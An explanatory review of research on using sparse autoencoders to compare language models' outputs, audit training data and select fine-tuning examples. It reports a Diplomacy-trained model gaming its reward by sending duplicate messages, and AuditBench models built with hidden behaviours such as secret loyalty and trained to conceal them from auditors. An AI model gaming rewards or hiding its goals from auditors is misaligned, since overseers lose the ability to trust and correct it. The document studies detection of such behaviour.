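The clustered notes also led to the same main finding as the SAE for two of the three frontier models. Both methods found Grok-4's closing invitations (46 points with each) and GPT-OSS-120B's tables (35 points with clustering, 38 with the SAE). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods' scores differed largely because of wording. The clustering pipeline described "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", which were 13 points more common than in the runner-up. The SAE hypothesis was about phrases like "Of course!" and scored 51 points.

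When only two sets of replies were compared, the baselines usually produced more hypotheses that passed. Jiang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of replies in which at least one hypothesis applied to the target alone. The SAE had better coverage in the comparisons of ten models and similar or slightly worse coverage in the others. Small differences can also matter more than large ones. According to the summarised notes, LLaVA-Next reasoned badly 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna-7B and made serious factual errors 2 percentage points more often. The SAE's hypotheses included neither trait, although a developer would probably care about them more than about sarcasm.

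The reported saving of two to eight times refers to tokens processed while generating hypotheses.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarised notes | Clustered notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets among ten models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Evaluation and deployment prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

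The saving in tokens is largest with ten models because the program can reuse the stored embeddings, while the baselines have to process all the replies again for each target. With two models, the saving is only about twofold. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation, since most of the SAE's tokens in the first and last rows went through a model with 70 billion parameters. The counts exclude the judge, which has to process every reply regardless of the method used to propose hypotheses.

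### Five generations of OpenAI models

The same stored embeddings can show how a developer's models change over time. Jiang and colleagues collected replies to 1,000 prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept the latents whose frequency rose with every release, relabelled the 50 with the largest total increase, and had a judge count the traits again.

With each generation, replies more often discussed trade-offs or criticisms, used list-like layouts and included hyphenated technical terms. Other traits appeared suddenly. With GPT-4.1, the models began to end replies with a personal follow-up, such as an offer to explore one detail further.

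Even with a rise required at every step, about 500 of the SAE's 61,521 labelled latents could pass by chance, because five numbers in random order are ascending once in 120 times. Ranking the latents by the size of the rise and recounting with a judge removes most of that risk. Reply length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it affects the judge's counts as well as the latents.

They also looked for habits that depend on the prompt by finding pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the reply, whose correlation strengthened over the generations. They chose one of about 70 such pairs, largely because it interested them. It suggested that newer models increasingly treat objects as if they were alive when playing a character. They tested this on 185 new role-play prompts written to fit the hypothesis, which is a stronger test than recounting the old replies. The habit did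 become more common, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time.

OpenAI has since replaced all five models, so these results show how its models changed up to 2025 and may not apply to the newest ones.

### Whether a plain language model does as well

Kempf and colleagues ran the most direct test of the SAE's advantage, with an improved baseline and new measures of quality. Besides the two models with planted behaviours described earlier, they compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version. The preview used tables in 13.9% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the stable release, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%.

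Both methods used 1,000 prompts to form hypotheses and 500 new ones to test them, which Jiang and colleagues had not done. The language-model pipeline discarded any cluster in which less than 65% of the notes pointed to the same model. In the SAE method, the reader model now saw the prompt along with the reply, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions. The method also returned 40 hypotheses instead of ten.

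They object to using the verified difference in frequency as the measure of success, because it mixes two things. For a given hypothesis, let $f$ be the share of prompts on which the judge sees the trait more in one reply than in the other, and let $a$ be the share of those cases in which the predicted model shows it more. The difference is then

$$d = f\,(2a - 1)$$

A trait that separates the models on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted direction, gives $d = 0.1$. So does a trait that separates them on every prompt, but in the predicted direction only 55% of the time. The first could be a rare and dangerous behaviour, while the second is barely better than chance. Frequency ($f$) and accuracy ($a$) are therefore reported separately. Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was.

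| Method | Hypothesis (shortened) | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Gives potentially harmful advice in an overconfident way | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| SAE | Uses more table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

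Overall, the methods were close in accuracy, frequency and interest. Both averaged above 87% accuracy on the two models with planted behaviours. On the Gemini versions, the SAE averaged 72% and the language model 63%. The clearest gap was in abstraction, where the language model averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and the SAE 2.4 to 3.5. Usually, more of the language model's hypotheses also held up when checked against the data that had produced them.

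Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, with the SAE better at details of wording and format and the language model better at broad behaviour. The more abstract hypothesis is not always more useful, since an engineer looking for the cause of a formatting fault may prefer the one about pipes and hyphens.

The judge is a weak point for both methods. When Kempf and colleagues used it to look for the planted assumption that the user was female, it counted advice to dress modestly, "especially for women", as evidence of the assumption in one reply and as neutral in another. The new measures also apply only to hypotheses a method proposes, so they do not measure how many true differences it misses.

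No published reply to this study seems to exist, and the two groups are not really opponents, since Neel Nanda is an author of both papers. The results also conflict less than the titles suggest. Kempf and colleagues compared two models at a time, the setting in which Jiang and colleagues had found the SAE's smallest advantage and had said that language models remain useful. None of the new measures covers cost. No one has yet tested the improved baseline on comparisons of one model with many others, where the SAE saved the most tokens and had the best coverage.

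### Contexts in which one model predicts better

All these comparisons use text that the models wrote. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead compares how well two models predict existing text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that come next. Perplexity is an average over a whole corpus, so it can hide large differences on particular kinds of text.

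BehaviorBox represents each word by 768 numbers from an embedding model that reads the surrounding text, plus the probability that each of the two language models gave the word. Because only two of the 770 numbers are probabilities, an SAE could reconstruct the input well without encoding them. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scaled the probabilities up until they made up 70% of the input's total magnitude. At 90%, the latents grouped words almost entirely by the gap between the two probabilities rather than by meaning, and most latents never activated.

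The researchers trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and papers. For each latent, they took up to 50 of the words that activated it most. They kept the latent if the typical gap between the models was large, either in absolute terms or as a ratio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described what the words for each remaining latent had in common.

One comparison used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open language model. The larger model was better at predicting old or phonetic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". It typically gave these words a probability only 0.03 higher than the smaller model did, but that made them nearly five times as likely. The larger model was also better at predicting stage directions and the double commas in old parish registers. The smaller one was better at predicting notes that point to illustrations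 in digitised books, which four nearly identical latents picked up.

Perplexity would not have revealed these differences, and it was a poor guide even to their number. The 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, yet comparisons between the two families produced the most latents. The chat version of Llama 2 had much worse perplexity than the base version (13.9 against 9.9) but was better on 17 of the 26 latents that separated them.

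Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether such differences carry over to writing by having the larger Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models generate 500 texts each without a prompt. They counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that they had linked to one model or the other using the latents. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the predicted model's texts. This is good evidence that the differences are real, though the strings are mostly punctuation and formatting. The method also requires the probability of each word, which is unavailable for many closed models, and a new SAE for every pair of models. Training runs with different random starting points produced partly different latents.

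### Transcripts from reinforcement learning

Researchers can also compare versions of a model from different stages of a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded actions. The average reward shows whether training works, but not what the model has learned to do. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters learned as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other.

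The main analysis covered 900 game transcripts of about 50,000 tokens each. It used a Gemma model with an SAE of 262,000 latents to find latents whose activity in the player's own turns rose or fell during training. Single latents often meant little, so a language model grouped related ones. For example, it combined "Empire", "royal titles" and references to Napoleon into the hypothesis that the model being trained increasingly plays an emperor. For comparison, a language model summarised every game, then every batch of games, and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

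Three experts rated hypotheses from each source. In a separate test, LLM judges saw two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which was which, with and without the hypothesis.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Improved guesses significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped latents | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single latents | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
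| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The experts slightly preferred the summaries, although these did worst in the test. However, the test favours latents because one excerpt in each pair came from a passage chosen to show the behaviour. The excerpts were also only 250 tokens long, which is enough to show a royal title but rarely enough to show a strategy that unfolds over a whole game.

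People found the hypotheses harder to use than the judges did. When 32 volunteers tried the same task, their accuracy rose by 52 points if they knew that the model divides the map into spheres of influence, but fell by 28 if they knew that it switches into foreign languages, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign words. Only one hypothesis from the summaries helped, a growing focus on opposing Germany. These estimates are very uncertain because the 277 answers were spread over 18 hypotheses, or about 15 answers each. Most of the studies of SAE hypotheses went no further than asking people whether a hypothesis seemed useful, which is an easier test.

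The transcripts also showed the model gaming its reward. It earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases, and one latent showed that it had learned to send duplicates. While investigating this, Yan and colleagues noticed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword searches confirmed both kinds of duplication. The cause of the duplicate messages is fairly clear, because the researchers had written the reward.

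In a second training run that failed to improve, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game stayed flat. In the successful run, it began to change at the sixth training step, three steps before the rewards of the two runs diverged. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from only two runs, and a simple count of the relevant command might have given the same warning if someone had thought to make one.

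Finally, Yan and colleagues put ten of the behaviours into the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the instructions and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, the p-value should be slightly above 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. They did not test which of the ten behaviours helped.

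### Reading the model's own activations

Comparing texts can reveal only behaviours that appear in them. An auditor with access to a model's weights can instead run an SAE on the model's own activations to look for hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked.

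An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. The SAE tool listed the most active latents at each token for 50 general questions, excluding positions where a language model had found no common theme among the latents. The tool used Goodfire's SAEs at layer 50, as Jiang and colleagues did for their reader model.

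With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which needed no access to activations, raised success to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many plain-text openings, which the audited model continued outside the chat format. Some other tools that use activations helped on the models that were easiest to audit, but one that steered the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

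Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools can produce relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. The agent may call the tool too rarely, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn it into a hypothesis. A stronger agent might therefore make better use of the latents. The tool also listed the latents active in one model, including all those active in ordinary Llama. An auditor who has the original model could first subtract how often each latent is active in it, as in the comparisons of text, but none of the 13 configurations did this.

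## Finding artefacts in training data and testing their effect on models

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for the source of a behaviour, such as opening replies with "Of course!", and then test whether a model trained on the data shows the same behaviour. They can also change the data, retrain the model and measure how the behaviour changes, which gives the best evidence that the data caused it.

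### Correlations in comments and web text

Researchers can find odd patterns in a dataset without training a model on it. Jiang and colleagues used NPMI to search for correlated pairs of latents in 5,000 texts from the Pile and 5,000 from CivilComments, a collection of public comments from news sites. In CivilComments, latents for offensive language tended to activate in the same comments as latents for race, gender and religion. The researchers then used an LLM judge to check the comments for the broader concepts, such as mentions of women or black people, and confirmed most of these correlations.

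A toxicity filter trained on such comments may learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. Researchers already used CivilComments to study this kind of bias, so the finding was not new, but it shows that the method can find a real problem that nobody specified in advance. The judge's definition of "offensive" included anything "questionable", so the correlation may reflect heated arguments as well as abuse.

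In the Pile, the method found a correlation between biographies and category labels, in addition to the one between software and questions described earlier. The biographies with category labels were Wikipedia articles, which carry these labels as metadata. Both correlations result from the Pile's composition, because Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are two of its main sources.

To check whether the pairs were truly correlated, Jiang and colleagues recomputed NPMI from the judge's answers and compared the SAE's pairs with 100 random pairs of latents, pairs that a language model proposed after reading the texts in batches of 1,000, and pairs from a correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that lets themes occur together. Most random pairs had a low NPMI. The SAE's pairs generally scored higher than those from the language model and the topic model. Jiang and colleagues compared whole distributions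 and set no threshold for confirming a pair, so there is no single percentage of confirmed pairs. The comparison also favours the SAE, because they selected its pairs for high NPMI but asked the language model for correlations "even if small".

The language model's list for the Pile did include one of the two correlations that Jiang and colleagues highlight. Several of its pairs linked programming to a question-and-answer format, one of them with a verified NPMI of 0.83. Other pairs were true but obvious, such as medical research and medical terminology (0.94). The list for CivilComments was worse. None of its pairs seems to connect offensive language with race or gender, and the topics in one pair, criticism of the media and Russian interference in elections, never appeared in the same comment in the judge's sample.

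### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues went further with Tulu-3, an open language model with public training data. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of prompts with example answers. A model trained on such a collection can learn accidental links between a kind of prompt and a kind of answer.

They took 10,000 of these examples and searched for latents in the prompts that correlated with latents in the responses. Latents for maths, lists and LaTeX (a code for typesetting formulas) in the prompts correlated with latents for "hope" in the responses. They read the examples and found that many of the solutions to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which explained the correlation.

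Not every maths problem had this sentence in its solution, so they looked for what distinguished the problems that did. By examining further correlations and comparing parts of the dataset, they identified five features of the prompt that might trigger the sentence, and confirmed that the maths prompts with the sentence in their responses had these features. They then had a language model write new problems that varied the features. Each problem was about either maths or coding. It had two or three numbered parts, a single part, or a single part with its information presented as a list. It involved a named character, an unnamed one, or no character at all.

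Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and used it on new maths problems with several parts and a character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. Tulu-3 also used the phrase on some coding questions with several parts and a character, and less often on single-part questions without a character. Its use of the phrase therefore depended partly on the form of the problem, not only its subject. A developer who tested only maths problems would have underestimated how widely the model used the phrase.

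Tulu-3's developers had used another language model to generate the maths data, and their formatting instructions required it to include the phrase. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the developers also meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

The new prompts are good evidence of what triggers the habit, because the researchers controlled what varied. The evidence that the habit came from this dataset is less direct, because nobody retrained Tulu-3 without the phrase. But the same wording appears in the data and the comparison model never uses it, so another source seems very unlikely.

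An SAE may not have been necessary to find the phrase. Its wording is fixed, so counting the most common sentences in the responses would probably have revealed it, though not which prompts it went with. Jiang and colleagues did not try this. They did ask a language model to find correlations in the same 10,000 examples, but none of its hypotheses mentioned the phrase. Most described expected patterns, such as word problems with several steps getting step-by-step solutions.

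### Flipping labels and retraining

Movva and colleagues used WIMHF, their method for auditing preference data, to find that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, even when the refused request is toxic. They then took up to 1,000 pairs of responses on which the refusal latent had its largest values and swapped the winner and the loser, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the altered data and another on the original data.

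They tested the models on RewardBench 2, in which a reward model has to give the best of several responses the highest score. The model trained on the original votes was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Safety accuracy rose as they flipped more pairs, reaching 46.2% with 1,000 flips. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, which include maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

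This is the clearest case in which a pattern found with latents led to a change in the data that changed a model. The two training sets differed only in the flipped labels, which came from a small part of the data. The full data came from two LMArena releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes. However, the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The error margins reflect the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. Movva and colleagues also tested only the reward model, so the effect on a chatbot trained with it is unknown.

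Flipping is a crude repair because a large value means only that one response refuses much more clearly than the other, not that the refusal was right. If the procedure flips every pair at the top of the ranking, it also reverses the few votes in which the visitor already preferred the refusal. Deleting the pairs would avoid this, but Movva and colleagues did not report how well deletion works.

They also used the flipped votes to recalculate the chatbots' Elo ratings on the leaderboard. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. After 1,000 flips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Newer models with high ratings tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often.

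These shifts are surprisingly large. If the 1,000 flips were spread evenly over 30 models, each model would have about 67 changed results. For two evenly matched models, 50 points correspond to about 7 percentage points in win rate. So 67 changes would move a model 50 points only if it had fewer than about 1,000 results. The flips may have been concentrated on a few models, or the calculation may have used only part of the votes. The direction of the changes is more credible than their exact size.

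Adjusting the ratings also changes what they measure, so the adjusted ratings are not simply more accurate. The original ratings measure what visitors liked, and the adjusted ones add a rule that refusing a toxic request should win. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may well want that rule, but adopting it is a value judgement that can't be derived from latents.

### Whether a judge could have picked the same pairs

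Once someone has described the problem, the latent may no longer be necessary. An LLM judge could read every pair and mark those in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, or a safety classifier could flag pairs whose winning response is harmful. Both methods would look for a known concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which makes an earlier version of the argument about discovery, concedes that SAEs may be less effective for known concepts.

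Movva and colleagues had used a judge for a closely related task, finding the pairs with an explicit refusal, which made up 8.8% of the dataset. At the prices in the HypotheSAEs guide, judging 240,000 short texts such as restaurant reviews would cost about $21. Pairs of chatbot replies are much longer, but the cost would still be modest for a developer. A judge could also tell a justified refusal from an excessive one. The latent cannot do this reliably because it is computed without the prompt.

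The latent has the practical advantage of ranking the pairs by strength without extra work, so a developer can start with the clearest cases. Researchers could easily test whether this ranking is better than a judge's. They could have the latent, a judge and a safety classifier each choose 1,000 pairs, flip the labels, and train a reward model on each version of the data. No such comparison seems to exist, so the 37-point gain shows that repairing these labels helps, but not that using an SAE to select them does.

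The SAE's main contribution would then be finding the problem, though other methods could find it too. Earlier work had already reported that training on LMArena data makes models less safe, and the SAE was one way to trace that harm to particular examples. Inverse Constitutional AI, the prompting method that Movva and colleagues compared with WIMHF, missed the problem. But they also mention that Zeng and colleagues had found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety, using a method that prompts language models and clusters the results.

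### Choosing varied training data

Latents can also show what a dataset lacks. Developers want varied examples for fine-tuning, and with an SAE they can measure variety by counting how many different latents a dataset activates. Counting different words gives higher scores to datasets with unusual vocabulary, and the average distance between dense embeddings doesn't show which kinds of text are missing.

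Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, used this count to choose examples for instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample prompts and answers so that it learns to follow instructions. They trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded which latents each example activated strongly. Their greedy method goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps an example only if it activates a latent that no kept example has activated. For example, if the kept examples have already activated latents for cooking, lists and questions, the method would skip another list of recipes but keep a recipe in French. When no remaining example adds a latent, the method clears its record of activated latents and starts again.

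A second method, meant for larger selections, keeps an example if the overlap between its latents and those already covered is below 80%. The printed formula divides the overlap by the number of latents covered so far. Almost every example would soon pass that test, so the program probably works differently.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on each selection and tested the resulting models on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed under the more lenient scoring. The training examples came from two public collections, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and WizardLM (70,000).

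| Selection method | Alpaca: 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 examples | WizardLM: 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, greedy | 44.9 / 43.7 / 39.0 | 40.1 / 51.0 / 48.2 |
| SAE, limited overlap | 37.4 / 42.9 / 43.7 | 41.3 / 44.2 / 48.4 |
| Longest instructions | 35.4 / 43.3 / 42.0 | 38.6 / 45.1 / 47.7 |
| Longest responses | 34.5 / 37.1 / 36.8 | 40.3 / 43.5 / 45.0 |
| Distance between dense vectors | 33.0 / 36.5 / 37.9 | 38.3 / 44.5 / 46.4 |
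| Tags for the user's intention | 30.3 / 35.3 / – | 41.1 / 46.2 / 47.4 |
| All examples | 48.7 | 52.0 |

In every column, one of the two SAE methods has the best score. With 3,000 WizardLM examples, the greedy method scored within about a point of training on all 70,000. But neither SAE method is reliably better than the other, and in four of the six columns the lead over the best method without an SAE is less than two points. The largest lead, with 1,000 Alpaca examples, is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 37.5 instead of 44.9 for what appears to be the same setting. That would shrink the lead from 9.5 points to about two. If the two figures come from separate training runs, chance alone can produce differences larger than most of those between the methods.

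Length is another concern, because Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of latents it activates. They use this to argue that choosing the longest responses worked well in earlier research because longer responses cover more concepts. But it also means that a count of latents is partly a measure of length. Both SAE methods also start with the longest instructions, and choosing by instruction length alone did almost as well in several columns of the results table.

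The benefit appears much bigger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo and a correction removes the advantage of longer replies. The model trained on 5,000 examples from the greedy method won 22.8% of these comparisons, against 9.6% for choosing examples by dense vectors and 7.0% for choosing the longest responses. Length alone therefore cannot explain the benefit. The choice of examples made little difference on tests of knowledge, and the advantage on IFEval was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

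More recent methods combine coverage with other criteria. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (2026) sorts training examples into broad groups by meaning, then chooses those in each group that add new latents. This should prevent a selection from covering many narrow latents in one subject while neglecting another. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) applies the idea to images and distinguishes common latents, which show whether a selection represents the whole collection, from rare ones, which add variety.

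None of these selection methods requires labels for the latents. They can make a training set better or worse, but a developer won't learn what was missing unless someone labels the latents.

### Writing examples for missing concepts

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) do use labels in *Less is Enough*, because they want a language model to write the missing examples. They start from a small training set and a larger anchor set, a collection of texts that represents the task. GPT-4o mini reads the passages that most strongly activate each latent, summarises them and decides whether the latent is relevant to the task. When the task was detecting toxic requests, it accepted a latent active on questions about whom to rob and rejected one active only on the word "According".

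Feature activation coverage is the share of the anchor set's relevant latents that the training data also activates:

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{\lvert F_{train} \cap F_{anchor}\rvert}{\lvert F_{anchor}\rvert}$$

where $F_{train}$ and $F_{anchor}$ are the relevant latents active in each set. If the anchor set activates 200 relevant latents and the training set activates 120 of them, coverage is 0.6 and 80 latents are missing.

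For each missing latent, a language model writes a few texts from the latent's description, and the SAE measures how strongly each text activates the latent. The program then shows the language model one text with strong activation and one with weak activation, prompts it to write more like the first, and keeps only new texts whose activation exceeds a threshold. Without the contrasting pair, the method covered fewer of the missing latents.

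Li and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error of a model trained on synthetic data:

$$\text{error} \le 2C\,\Delta_{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{gen}) + \text{sampling error}$$

$C$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $\Delta_{TV}$ measures how far the distribution of synthetic texts, $\mathcal{D}_{gen}$, is from that of the real task, $\mathcal{D}$. They show that making the distributions of latents more similar lowers an upper bound on this distance. Coverage is only a rough proxy for that similarity because it ignores frequency. A dataset with one question about burglary and a thousand about cheating in exams has the same coverage as one with equal numbers of each.

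They compared their data with synthetic data from seven other methods on four kinds of task. The table shows three of the tasks and the strongest competing methods. The score for toxicity detection is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most toxic requests with few false alarms. The score for instruction following is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

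| Training data | Toxicity detection | Reward modelling (accuracy) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 62.9 | 1.8 |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 71.2 | 7.2 |
| Magpie | 44.2 | 72.8 | 6.0 |
| SynAlign | 58.8 | 70.7 | 11.3 |
| Texts for missing latents | 62.6 | 76.2 | 20.3 |

Their method was also best at the fourth task, steering a model's behaviour. Its lead on toxicity is no larger than the reported spread between results (about 4 points for both methods), but its lead on instruction following is large. A model trained on 2,000 of their synthetic examples matched the win rate of one trained on 300,000 examples from Magpie, which has a language model generate instructions from almost nothing.

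Some of this success may come from the anchor set rather than the SAE, because the anchor set shows which concepts matter, while several of the competing methods start from few or no examples of the task. A fairer test would give a language model the same anchor set and ask it to list topics missing from the training data, then write examples for them. Li and colleagues did find that latents gave better results than clusters of dense embeddings.

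Across datasets for toxicity detection, coverage correlated at 0.95 with performance, while common measures of variety in words, grammar or embeddings correlated only weakly. Better methods might happen to raise both coverage and performance, so an experiment that varied coverage directly is more informative. Li and colleagues wrote texts for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing latents, and performance rose with each increase, even when they fixed the total at 200 texts. Adding texts without covering more latents helped only slightly.

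Li and colleagues also tested whether the missing concepts depend on the model whose activations the SAE reads. Data written to fill the gaps found with Llama 3.1 8B raised toxicity detection by 10 points for Llama, 20 for Mistral 7B and 17 for Qwen2 7B. Qwen2 gained more from Llama's latents than from its own. This makes sense if the latents represent properties of the texts, which any model can learn from. However, Llama scored only 49.1 in this experiment, compared with 62.6 in the main comparison and 58.8 for SynAlign. The main result therefore seems to depend on settings such as the number of texts per latent, which raised performance when they varied it.

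The method has so far worked for tasks that depend on a text's subject or tone. Li and colleagues got less promising early results on maths problems and programming. They suspect that latents from a single layer cannot represent a chain of reasoning that a model carries out over many layers. A set of maths problems can cover every topic and still lack the kind of argument a model needs to learn.

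## Checks on whether the latents and their labels can be trusted

A list of the latents missing from a dataset is useful only if the latents form a reasonable inventory of what texts contain and their labels describe them correctly. Most other uses of SAEs also depend on these two conditions to some extent. Researchers who tested SAEs directly have found several faults, some of which matter much more than others when exploring a dataset.

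### Latents that change from run to run

An SAE's random starting weights affect which latents it learns, because very different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in another. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produced it, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

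Two SAEs trained in separate runs on a small model, Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The proportion of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were compared. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents had lower label scores on average, but many were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A single run therefore misses readable latents that another run would produce.

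Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because these SAEs were smaller and the researchers compared only decoder weights. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. However, a latent that hardly affects next-word prediction can still matter to a social scientist, because a rare phrase may strongly indicate a speaker's party.

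More training data makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For one common design, the share of matching latents rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents have settled. The shares of matching latents may be too high, because in two of the three example pairs the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, which suggests that both runs started from the same random weights.

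The evidence is more encouraging for SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) used 90 million texts and SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latent directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%, so similar data alone is unlikely to explain the overlap between SAEs. The common latents were the most likely to persist. All three authors also worked on HypotheSAEs, so they have an interest in the result.

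HypotheSAEs usually trains smaller SAEs on far less text. Fewer latents should make the results more stable and less data should do the opposite, but none of these experiments tests that combination. An analyst can check stability by retraining the SAE with another seed, which takes minutes at this size.

### Readable latents from random networks

Good fidelity scores do not prove that an SAE has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the resulting latents scored about as well as labels for latents from the trained model. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

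A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so a latent can learn to recognise the word. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers, where the trained model's latents responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word 'average'" can have excellent fidelity but provide no more information than a word count. Analysts who want broader concepts can check how many different tokens activate a latent.

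In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Labels for this SAE's latents predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 90% for a fully trained SAE. On a test of how well single latents detect known concepts, the partly random SAE scored 0.69 and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

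This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting direction. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder weights instead, only about 30% of the latents had label scores above 0.7, so training the encoder seems to matter a great deal for readable latents.

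For dataset analysis, it doesn't matter whether a language model uses a latent in its own computation, as long as the latent tracks something in the texts. The fairest random baseline would run the whole procedure with a partly random SAE and count the hypotheses that pass when tested on new texts. In the closest existing test, Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with raw embedding entries and got a third fewer significant hypotheses.

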